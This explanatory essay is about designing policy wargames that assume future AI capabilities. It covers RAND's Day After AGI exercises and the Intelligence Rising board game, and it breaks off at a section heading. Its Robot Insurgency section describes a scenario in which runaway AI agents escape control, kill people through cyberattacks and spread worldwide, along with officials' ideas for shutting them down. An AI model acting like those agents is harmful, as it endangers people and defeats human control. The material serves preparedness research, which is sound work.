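# Designing wargames that assume AI abilities beyond today's

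## What these games are and how they differ from forecasts and rehearsals

In a wargame, people take assigned roles, make decisions and face the consequences, without real forces or events. The modern form comes from Prussia, where von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules in the 1820s for moving imaginary troops. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and brought the game into the army, and other countries soon copied it. Businesses, universities and emergency services now use wargames too, and many involve no fighting. For example, a dozen people might sit around a table playing ministers who must answer a cyberattack before they know who launched it.

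In some games about artificial intelligence (AI), the organisers ask players to accept, for a few hours, that AI can do something nobody has yet shown it doing, and then to decide how to respond. Whether this is sensible depends on what the organisers hope to learn. They need different games for predicting what will happen, for practising, and for thinking through a situation that nobody has met. People confuse these games partly because they look much the same from the outside.

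### The parts of a game

Wargamers have no single agreed definition of a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) offers a working definition of a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* also includes competition short of war, and its definition has three elements: players make decisions, something resists them, and they have to respond to the results. NATO calls this resistance friction, and it can come from an opponent, a shortage of money or missing information.

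Players usually sit in small teams, each with a role and a goal. The red team plays the opponent or looks for ways a plan can fail. British usage separates these two jobs and reserves "red cell" for the opponent's side. The white cell runs the game and rules on what happens. In a small game, it may be one person, the facilitator.

Play advances in turns, each representing a stretch of time in the story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, describes a game about runaway AI agents in which one week passes between the two turns. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games in which a turn covers one or two years. Players in these games negotiate, choose private and public actions, and then hear from the facilitator how the world has changed. The white cell can also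 hand out injects, which are new information such as an intelligence report.

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. Suppose a player orders the theft of a rival's AI model. Under free adjudication, an experienced umpire judges whether the theft succeeds. Under rigid adjudication, the result comes from a rule or a table, often with dice. Semi-rigid adjudication lets the umpire overrule that result, and under consensual adjudication the players and umpires agree on one. The UK Ministry of Defence ranks adjudication ahead of every other design choice. It also advises umpires to use a light touch, because an umpire who rules too freely can become the dominant player.

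The game ends with a debrief. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator reveals what the players could not see, the players judge how well they served their roles' goals, and anyone who disagreed with a ruling records the disagreement. A run is one playing of a game with one group.

Games also differ in length. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places decision games among the shortest. Players read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do and explain their reasons, all within an hour or two. Their answers usually have no consequences in the game, so nobody needs to adjudicate, and by NATO's test such a game barely counts as a wargame. A tabletop exercise, which is a guided discussion of a scenario, takes more preparation, but one facilitator can often run it alone. Multi-day games can last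 more than a week and may need a large white cell and many note-takers. Planning one takes months, sometimes over a year.

Matrix games, which can be short or long, are named for how they are adjudicated. In the British account, a player proposes an action and gives several reasons why it should work, opponents give reasons why it should not, and after a short, timed argument the group reaches a result that binds everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe something closer to a scoring grid, in which the resources behind an action help determine whether it succeeds. Because the term is used for both methods, it helps to check which one a designer means.

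Much of the appeal of tabletop exercises for AI is that they take little time and effort. Smith and colleagues designed theirs to last two hours and need no preparation, so that they could put the same scenario to very different groups. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that put another RAND scenario, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, to 119 people.

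### The capability assumption, the baseline and the date

The capability assumption is what the organisers tell players to accept about AI abilities that nobody has demonstrated by the day of play. The baseline is everything in the scenario that matches the real world on that day. Smith and colleagues give an unusually clear baseline. They set the story 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to expect much the same technology and geopolitics as today, with the same weak points. Players are to assume that anything the scenario leaves out remains as it is in the current year. The game then adds the capability assumption. By the second turn, AI agents that nobody controls have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories.

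Armies played wargames with capabilities they lacked long before AI. Between the world wars, Germany had only a skeletal army, and the peace terms forbade it much of the equipment its officers wanted to study. The officers read about the First World War, watched foreign manoeuvres and then played map games with units that had the equipment they had seen. The UK Ministry of Defence credits these games with a large part in the doctrine that the rest of the world would call Blitzkrieg. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because the officers could study tanks that already existed, while designers of these games have to imagine AI systems that no one has built.

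"Beyond current AI" also means very little without a date. The first turn of the RAND game is set in late 2025 or early 2026. When the designers began running it in spring 2025, that was less than a year away, closer than the 12 to 18 months they describe. It is now in the past. Players using the scenario today with its original dates would have to imagine a history that did not happen. Moving the dates forward would change the baseline even if the wording stayed the same, because "the current year" would refer to a year with different AI.

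An ability that no system had when the designer wrote the game may also be ordinary by the time a later group plays it, which turns the game into a rehearsal even though nobody redesigned it. Naming a level of AI instead of a date does not solve this problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI able to do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. But Smith and colleagues point out that experts disagree about the definition, and that some make it depend on how fast the system could go on to surpass people. Two players told to assume AGI may therefore picture quite different systems.

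### One question asked three ways

A designer could build at least three games around the question of what a government should do if one company's AI can do the work of the company's whole research staff.

In a predictive game, the designer offers the outcome as evidence of what will probably happen. The players should resemble the officials and executives who would be involved. The designer sets the AI's abilities to match the best available forecast for a stated year and runs the game with many groups. If ministers took control of the company in most runs, the designer would report that as the likely response.

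In a realistic game, players rehearse decisions under conditions they would recognise from today or expect in the near future. They work with existing laws and ministries, and with an AI system not far from ones they have used. For example, an AI company might telephone the government to say that its AI now does a large share of the company's research. Officials then have to work out who takes the call and what legal powers they have.

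An exploratory game starts from a premise, such as that since 1 March the company's AI has done everything its researchers used to do, to the same standard. The facilitator tells players that the premise is true and that they should not spend time disputing it. The rest of the world stays as it is. Players then work out what would follow and what they would need, however likely they think the premise is.

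| | Predictive | Realistic | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What players assume | The ability that forecasters expect by a stated date | Abilities that players know from today or expect soon | The AI does all the research staff's work, however likely or unlikely that is |
| What counts as success | The real government later acts as the players did | Officials find faults in present plans while they can still fix them | Players find needs, choices or options that nobody had listed |
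| What one may conclude | How a government will probably act, if many runs agree and the forecast holds | Whether present arrangements would cope with a case like this | What would follow, and what a government would need, if the assumption held |

Some evidence supports the predictive version. Avin and colleagues cite work in which Green, Graefe and Armstrong asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike did badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles and dealt with one another, their group decisions came much closer to the real ones. Those forecasts could be compared with real decisions, but nobody has any such decisions from a company whose AI has replaced its researchers. A predictive game about such a company could at most forecast what people would do if the assumption about AI came true. The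 players' choices are not evidence of whether it will.

Another difficulty is that this example depends on technology chief executives and the heads of AI laboratories. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but much less idea of how these people think.

Most practitioners reject treating a wargame's result as a prediction. The UK Ministry of Defence and NATO Allied Command Transformation both hold that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) notes that a game played once shows one potential future, and not necessarily the most likely one. More runs would show how much the result depends on who played, but they would not test the designer's guess about the AI, because every run relies on the same guess. Analysts can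 still learn why and how players arrived at an outcome, which is the value that the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, sees in wargames.

Realistic games have the advantage that someone can check them against the world. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. With the transports actually available, only 22 were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The game had exposed a shortage in the real fleet, which planners could then address.

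That advantage fades once the scenario goes beyond what players recognise, because they begin to ask whether it could happen at all. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), comes close to the example question. A leading American company asks the government for support after passing a threshold that it claims is AGI. Across six runs, participants found that they had to judge whether such technical claims were true, and their advice also depended on what each of them meant by AGI. This result is useful for studying how a government would check such a claim, but a designer who wants to know what the government should do when the claim is correct has to establish the AI's ability as a fact of the scenario before play starts.

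One reason to go that far is the lack of evidence. Elizabeth Bartels, a RAND designer of national security games, argued in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) that there are no real-world data on weapons or opponents that do not yet exist, so analysts do better to learn from wargames than to prove things with them. She would judge a game more by the insights it produces than by who wins. Avin and colleagues add a psychological reason. People tend to reject forecasts that differ from their own, yet readily accept the same events once they have happened; the attack on Pearl Harbor is one of their examples. Playing through an outlandish case at least gets people to consider it.

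A designer still can't make everything up. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that a desire for realism can completely ruin a wargame, but it also insists that players must find the results believable. A designer can follow both pieces of advice by applying them to different parts of the game. The assumption can be as strange as the question requires, but the ministries, budgets and laws in the baseline should work the way the players know they work, or the players will stop trusting the rulings.

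In practice, most games mix exploration with forecasting or rehearsal. Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic but not too conservative, and suggest that about one action in ten should be one the player thinks is only 10% likely. Girven, a member of RAND's team, describes the aim of its AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and also as a way to rehearse a crisis before it arrives. By Girven's count, the team had played 52 runs across nine scenarios. Those games use exploratory assumptions about AI to rehearse how officials would respond, which seems a reasonable mixture. Problems arise when people later treat the results of one kind of game as if they came from another. In *Adding Shots on Target*, Bartels (2017) distinguishes follow-up work that checks whether a game's results represent the real world from work that tests whether they carry over to other circumstances.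 She warns that people who read exploratory work as confirmation can stop investigating before they understand the problem.

### From Kahn's scenarios to four kinds of policy game

Planners have been preparing for futures without forecasting them since at least the 1960s. Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit strategists such as Herman Kahn at RAND with pioneering scenario analysis, in which planners write out several futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely and prepare for them. Analysts were also gaming nuclear catastrophes in that decade. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell later adopted an approach derived from Kahn's work, came through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors and made the technique popular in business. One company's success in one crisis is thin evidence that the method works, but it shows how a company can benefit from thinking through a crisis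 without having to judge it likely. A wargame adds players to the scenario, and their decisions can take it in directions its writer did not intend.

Some policy games about AI don't need to assume abilities beyond today's. Bartels, in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, divides games that inform policy into four kinds, and the need for such an assumption varies a good deal among them.

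System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. A game about how governments deal with AI companies now can be based on today's AI abilities. For a game about an AI company that no longer needs its researchers, the designer has to describe the situation to the experts, because they have no common picture of it to start from.

Alternative conditions games compare how people decide in different settings. When the settings differ in what AI can do, at least one version of the game needs the relaxed assumption, and another should leave it out for comparison.

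In an innovation game, players look for options that break with the status quo. A designer can base one on today's AI, but assuming more advanced abilities is especially useful here because it can make the familiar answer unworkable. For example, a government that learns what a laboratory is doing by talking to its researchers needs another way to find out once AI does their work.

Evaluation games judge what players do against a standard of what they ought to do. An imagined AI is least useful in these games because there is no agreed standard for handling one. An organiser could still check something narrower, such as whether officials informed the right people in time, but existing rules already set that standard, and a realistic game would test whether officials meet it just as well.

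Designers of AI games have handled the assumption of more capable AI in four main ways. Some change one thing and leave the rest of the world as it is, as RAND does in its Day After exercises. Others have players work through a technology tree, a chart showing the order in which future technologies must be developed. Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run, began this way. More cautious designers stay close to a forecast and go beyond present abilities only as far as they can defend. In experimental wargaming, researchers vary the AI's abilities between otherwise matching games and compare what the players do.

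## Granting one change and holding the rest of the world still

Smith and colleagues at RAND expect AGI policy to develop through crises, as governments respond to particular incidents. AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody knows what form they will take, and the researchers doubt that the US government can handle such a problem mainly by making policy in advance. If they are right, officials will have only a few days to make some of the most important decisions about AGI, using whatever powers, plans and contacts they already have.

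Officials can prepare for a crisis without knowing which one will come. Playing through a crisis in a game shows them which questions they cannot answer and which tools they lack, while there is still time to act. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of this work, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. For example, an agency that has to trace an attack within a day must hire the staff beforehand. Preparing this way does not require believing that AGI is close. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises both leaders who are bullish about AI and leaders who are bearish to be ready for events they could be forced to deal with this decade.

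This is a better argument for preparing in general than for preparing with any particular scenario. Officials have little time for exercises, and a morning spent on runaway AI agents may not help them much in a different crisis. RAND therefore runs many scenarios and looks for needs that turn up in several of them. To make that practical, its designers keep each exercise short and change only one thing about the world.

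### Nuclear weapons, then computer networks

RAND took the format from its own work of the early 1990s. The Cold War had just ended, and the US Air Force wanted to know how the country should respond if more states acquired nuclear weapons. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises in which groups of six to twelve people played advisers to the president. On "the day of", players faced a sudden change in who had nuclear weapons or who controlled them, and wrote the president a memo recommending a decision. The story then moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon, and they wrote another memo. Finally, the organisers took them back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and asked which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. This last step is backcasting, which means working back from an imagined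 future event to what people could have done before it.

The team ran four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one. The team had decided against a questionnaire because the percentages would have looked more precise than they were, and against a review of published work because it would have missed everyone in Washington who shapes policy without publishing. It also rejected a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. Each session could have taken a different course, making the groups' decisions hard to compare, and the staff would have been too busy running the game to watch the players.

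So the Day After method has no opposing team, which is a real loss. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a gaming blog, describes a 1964 exchange of drafts inside RAND in which Thomas Schelling, later a Nobel laureate in economics, explained why. He thought a game needed at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knew everything the other was planning. Without them, players cannot misread a threat or call a bluff. By that standard a Day After exercise is not a game, and RAND now mostly calls these events exercises.

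In return, RAND could put the same problem to many groups. When a scenario threatened major American interests, as in the Middle East and Korea, most players favoured military action but strongly preferred conventional weapons. In the other two scenarios they were inclined, without much enthusiasm, to stay out. Millot and colleagues made no statistical claim for these results. They believed they had found the main schools of thought that would compete in Washington, a modest aim that suits the method.

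The exercise that most resembles today's AI games came two years later. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran it six times between January and June 1995, revising it as they went, and reported on it in *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996). In the story, set in 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while computer and communication systems begin to fail in the United States and elsewhere. Players had to accept a kind of attack that nobody had yet carried out on that scale. *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* (1996), a brief on the same exercise, calls this kind of attack "now largely a hypothetical problem".

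Players concluded that the country might not know when it was under attack, or by whom. They wanted one office near the president in charge, a review of which systems were vulnerable, and a minimum set of information systems to keep the country running during an attack. Like the designers before them, they grew more worried the longer they talked. Perhaps they were learning, but Robert Levine, the critic in the 1964 exchange, had warned that a game can make a plausible scenario feel probable simply because players have lived through it and not the alternatives. An exercise with one scenario and no comparison group cannot separate the two effects.

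### Two hours with the president's advisers

A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. RAND invites 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge. In the usual version, they play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.

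Players do only light role play. Someone who plays the treasury secretary speaks for the treasury's interests and responsibilities, but does not have to imitate any real secretary or follow the department's past positions. This makes it easier to recruit players who have never held the job.

The first turn begins with an expert's briefing on the crisis, based on intelligence reports and public information. Players ask questions, discuss what the events mean for national security, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad. The players repeat these steps, and the facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first recommendation. In some runs they also backcast, as the nuclear players did.

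RAND writes both turns beforehand, so a group's advice in the first turn does not determine the crisis it faces in the second. This leaves the facilitator very little to adjudicate and keeps the runs comparable, but the players never learn whether their advice would have worked.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts who watched then compare the notes from several runs. They look for the judgments that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted, and the plans they wished someone had written, which RAND calls playbooks. Players request some of these explicitly and the analysts infer others from the discussion, so the final list depends partly on the analysts' judgment.

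The format depends on a frozen baseline, meaning that anything the scenario does not mention, including politics and foreign relations, stays as it is today. AI is improving so quickly that RAND's researchers wanted to see what a crisis might look like soon, so they set play only 12 to 18 months ahead.

The freeze has practical advantages too. Players can draw on what they already know about which agency is responsible for the power grid, what the law allows and how Beijing tends to react. If RAND moved the story to 2040, it would have to supply all of that in briefing papers, and the players would spend their two hours reading. The freeze also makes the results easier to act on. If a group finds that the government in the game can't do something, the real government probably can't either, and someone can start work on that gap the next day.

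William Jones defended much the same method in the 1964 exchange. Jones argued that a designer could get a useful scenario three or four years ahead by starting from "today's newspapers" and "interjecting only tomorrow's equipment". *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), from the same blog, appears alongside this argument. Jones pointed out that the Arab-Israeli conflict had existed for some time and would probably still exist in 1970, and that the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus was likely to persist too. Jones did not think the method perfect, only better than alternatives such as refighting the last war.

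By October 2025, Girven had counted 52 RAND runs of the format, on nine scenarios including one called Cyber Surprise. These runs took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 players a run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, published in October 2025, makes one of the series' largest assumptions. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to decide how to respond. Their options include military action against a suspected state and shutting down digital systems at home.

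A week later in the story, the players learn that the attack came from the runaway AI agents, not a state or terrorist group. The agents are now spreading worldwide. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND designed the scenario to cover two dangers, a huge cyberattack that uses AI and the loss of control over AI itself, but leaned towards the second. Smith and colleagues concede that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, and justify the choice by how large people often say the danger could be. This is a clear example of the exploratory approach, because the designers chose the assumption for its stakes and made no claim about its likelihood.

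In the first turn, the players' response depended almost entirely on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents could spread. Because a president can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, players wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and tell whether someone had launched it deliberately or accidentally lost control of an AI.

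The players also looked for no-regret options, meaning actions worth taking whichever explanation turned out to be true. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and for military assets such as command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even so, cutting off a data centre could do a lot of damage, and the players worried that they did not know what their emergency measures would do to the economy. *Planning and Preparedness* uses a stricter test, which is whether an investment would benefit a society even if the new danger never appeared. Better defences for the power grid would probably pass, but a plan for disabling the nation's delivery robots might not.

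All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Any targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Players suggested shutdown switches and manual backups, and some thought the switches would have to be physical, because an attacker might already control the software. When two groups backcast, they encountered the objection that such switches raise security and civil-rights problems of their own.

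The requests in the second turn were stranger. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but nobody knew how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to better understand what goals a rogue AI might have, and to have a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis began. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone was relying on to organise the response. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

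Much of this list has little to do with AI. The 1995 players also worried about not knowing who was attacking and wanted essential systems that would survive. They differed from the 2025 players on shutdowns, which most of them thought would not work as a defence. The AI assumption added a need to examine AI models quickly, some rules for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and, most importantly, a reason for the United States and China to be on the same side. An ordinary cyberattack scenario might well have produced the requests for backups and secure communications, but it would have been much less likely to make players choose between confronting China and seeking its help.

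Who plays also matters, given RAND's argument that officials should first meet the crisis in a game. RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, including 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted entirely of officials. In another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. All four groups wanted to know who had attacked them, which is informative because the groups were so different, but four runs cannot show how common any view is.

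### Smaller and larger assumptions

Players have to accept less in other scenarios in the series. In Two Moonshots, also from October 2025, players learn that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then the American company claims to have reached it. Players have to imagine only the plan and the claim, not any effect of AGI on the world. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice differed with their views on what being first would bring. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players agreed more on how to speed up the American companies. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation,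 and they also saw opportunities to give the companies government data, some of it classified.

A European version stays even closer to the present. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has funded and promoted, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make it work). Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer then no longer helps much.

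The officials debated at length whether they had a national crisis at all. Afterwards they wanted thresholds that everyone had agreed on in advance. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. They would not have faced that awkwardness in an exercise about an anonymous foreign attacker. They also found that they depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

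Viral Uplift, RAND's April 2026 scenario about an AI-generated virus, departs further from the present. Its players accept that the virus's accidental release has caused a pandemic and that several states and other groups are racing to obtain similar weapons. Across the ten exercises, Shenk and colleagues found players divided over whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or merely added to it, and over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is about as close as the series has come to a true no-regret option, because the same surveillance would help detect a natural outbreak.

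In most of these scenarios, despite their different assumptions, governments want to be able to judge for themselves what an AI system can do. The repetition is encouraging because the conclusion does not rest on any single guess about the future. But the designers usually left players without a trustworthy source on what the AI could do, which weakens the evidence. A fairer test would include a scenario in which the companies' information is reliable, to check whether officials still want their own.

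Who is at the table also affects the results. A group of presidential advisers will naturally ask for presidential powers. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws partly on five other RAND exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do. It starts from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage these risks in time. Private firms do most of the advanced research. In Robot Insurgency, the players repeatedly wanted to call these firms, but the groups consisted of officials and analysts.

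### Can one ability change on its own?

By the time AI agents could take over factories around the world, other things would have changed too. Their developer would probably have built weaker versions first, and other companies would have been close behind. Defenders would have had some of the same technology. Smaller incidents might already have alarmed governments into passing laws or buying backup systems. Robot Insurgency leaves all of this out, so it in effect sets a future attacker against present-day defences.

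Some players in every group saw part of the problem. They argued that stopping AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for developing them even while under attack. Because the game held the rest of the world still, they could only list these defences among the things the government lacked. In a world that contained such agents, the government might already have had some.

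RAND's reasoning is also slightly inconsistent. It sets the story close to the present because AI is moving fast, then tells players that the technological landscape has not changed much. Holding institutions still is easier to defend. The Treasury will still be there in a year, and the law on seizing a private data centre will probably be the same. Holding technology still is harder to defend, especially technology that depends on the ability the scenario has just granted. Jones's formula at least allowed for technological change, because "tomorrow's equipment" need not belong to one side.

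Levine called scenarios that depart far from current events "ersatz history" and thought they biased players' conclusions. In 1974 H. A. DeWeerd, who wrote scenarios at RAND, made the related complaint that designers usually start with the crisis they want and then invent a context that makes it plausible. He thought they would do better to build the context from current trends and see which crises emerge. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* also gives the practical reply that whoever pays for a game nearly always has a problem in mind already. The Day After designers do, but once they have their crisis, they could still ask what else would have to be true for it to happen and add the two or three changes that matter most.

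How much the omission matters depends on how people use the results. Many Robot Insurgency players concluded that present capabilities were inadequate and that a rogue AI on this scale might be almost impossible to stop. That conclusion is useful as an assessment of today's defences, but it would be too gloomy as a forecast because the defences would have improved as well. If a government responds by building backup systems, it risks only building more than it needs. Requiring a shutdown switch in every networked machine would be far more costly and might create a new target for attackers.

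The format also keeps other governments fixed. China matters greatly in Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots, but nobody plays it, so it does only what the designers have written. White House officials had tried a different approach. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that in 2022 the White House began scenario planning for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce met in the Situation Room with colleagues from the White House science office and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do in a race for AGI, including by "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises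 ended. The account is therefore good evidence that very senior people thought AGI worth gaming several years ago, but it doesn't show which method works better.

RAND could change more of the game's world while keeping the two-hour format, and Smith and colleagues suggest how. Future groups might play Robot Insurgency with the ability to trace the attack quickly, or with infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. Players in the original runs wanted these things, and new runs would show whether having them changes any decisions. If players know on the first day that a rogue AI is responsible and still cannot agree on whether to trust China, faster attribution would not have solved their problem.

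## Playing through a technology tree

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise puts players in a world with runaway AI agents but only today's defences. A designer can avoid that mismatch by starting the game in the present and letting players develop the AI themselves. Each advance makes others possible, for the players and their rivals. By the time anyone has very powerful AI, the players have already dealt with weaker versions and had the chance to prepare for stronger ones.

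The main example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams playing governments and technology companies race to develop advanced AI over about a decade of game time. Its designers have run versions of it since 2017.

### Why make players take the steps?

Avin and colleagues take part of their case for role play from Edward Parson, who thought it suited problems in which the outcome depends on how several parties' decisions interact, nobody has a clear list of the options, and large organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong added that role play is suitable when the parties are in conflict and people expect large changes, because forecasters can handle small ones by extrapolating. A race to build AI fits this description well if one already expects AI to change a great deal, but someone who doubts that will find little in this argument to persuade them.

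The steps also affect what players can learn. In a Day After exercise, the second turn is the same whatever the players recommended in the first, but in Intelligence Rising, players face the consequences of their earlier choices. Facilitators often saw a team reach the last turns in a strong position and then discover that a rival had stolen its work, because the team had never secured its systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also think a concrete path from the present to a very different future helps people imagine the change better than abstract discussion does.

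A game takes four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025), more than twice as long as a Day After exercise. An abridged version takes about three, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that their attempts to shorten the game had not worked well.

### From free role play to a board game

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role play about AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". Over the next two years, Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher developed the idea in games with almost no rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. In one game, three players playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union reached 2035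 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income and Chinese plans for a small city on Mars. AGI had apparently arrived too, but sources in the story put their confidence in its safety at figures from 25% to 75%.

These games were wide-ranging, but the designers found it hard to see patterns in them. The speed of AI progress in each game also depended on the facilitator's beliefs about it. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, the designers and several collaborators turned the role play into a structured game.

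The new version had eight players in four teams. Two teams were the governments of the United States and China, each with a president and a defence chief. The others were Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese company Tencent, each with a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory. The designers drew up a technology tree in which each technology came with products and capabilities that a team could develop.

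The first technology tree gave players too many choices. Some players chose research projects at random, some took the first one that looked good enough, and others aimed for one distant technology and ignored the rest. The designers suspected that real laboratories might have the same trouble. Even so, when they moved the game online in 2020, they cut the tree to two lanes. One covers AI that works with language and models the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments.

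The tree has four levels. At the top, players can develop either AGI, which here means a single system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of more specialised systems that could together do much the same work. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

Each team has scores for hard power (mostly military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power. All four teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. New AI applications can create "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce stability unless someone deals with them.

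*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the set of slides that introduces players to the game, lists the ways to win and lose:

- A team wins if one of its powers is three points higher than the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS.
- Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero.
- Everyone loses if any team develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety work.

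Nothing on this list lets all the teams win together. They still cooperate sometimes, but each has a reason to want to be first.

### One turn

A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour, and a game usually has four to six turns. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its talent to research or products. With only two actions, a government cannot attend to everything at once. Players may negotiate before they decide, but each team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen.

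Suppose that on the first turn Alphabet publicly opens research centres in Europe and Africa, secretly strengthens its cyberdefences and puts three units of talent into a general language model. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers and secretly tries to steal Tencent's research. China invests in chip factories and proposes talks on AI safety. Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits programmers through its video games. Players have made several of these moves in real games, though this combination is invented.

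The facilitator now resolves everything at once. For Alphabet's research, the facilitator rolls three six-sided dice, one for each unit of talent, and each five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, Alphabet's chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With a single unit of talent, it would have been 33%.

Suppose the roll succeeds. The general language model gives Alphabet a unit of talent and unlocks two projects. One is a product that continues a user's text, which would add a point to the company's budget. The other is automated propaganda, which would add a point of soft power. The American team's attempted theft fails, and the facilitator tells that team privately. The facilitator then describes the world two years later, and the next turn begins.

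If someone builds the propaganda tool and nobody does anything about disinformation, global stability falls. An American presidential election follows every second turn. The facilitator decides it with dice, taking account of events such as unemployment. The American team may then have to play a president of the other party, and the facilitators have found that even American players do this badly.

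By the second turn, language models are part of the game's world, and nobody has had to ask the players to assume them. The designers still built in the assumption by deciding that three units of talent could produce a language model in two years, and by choosing what that model would lead to.

### What happened in 43 games

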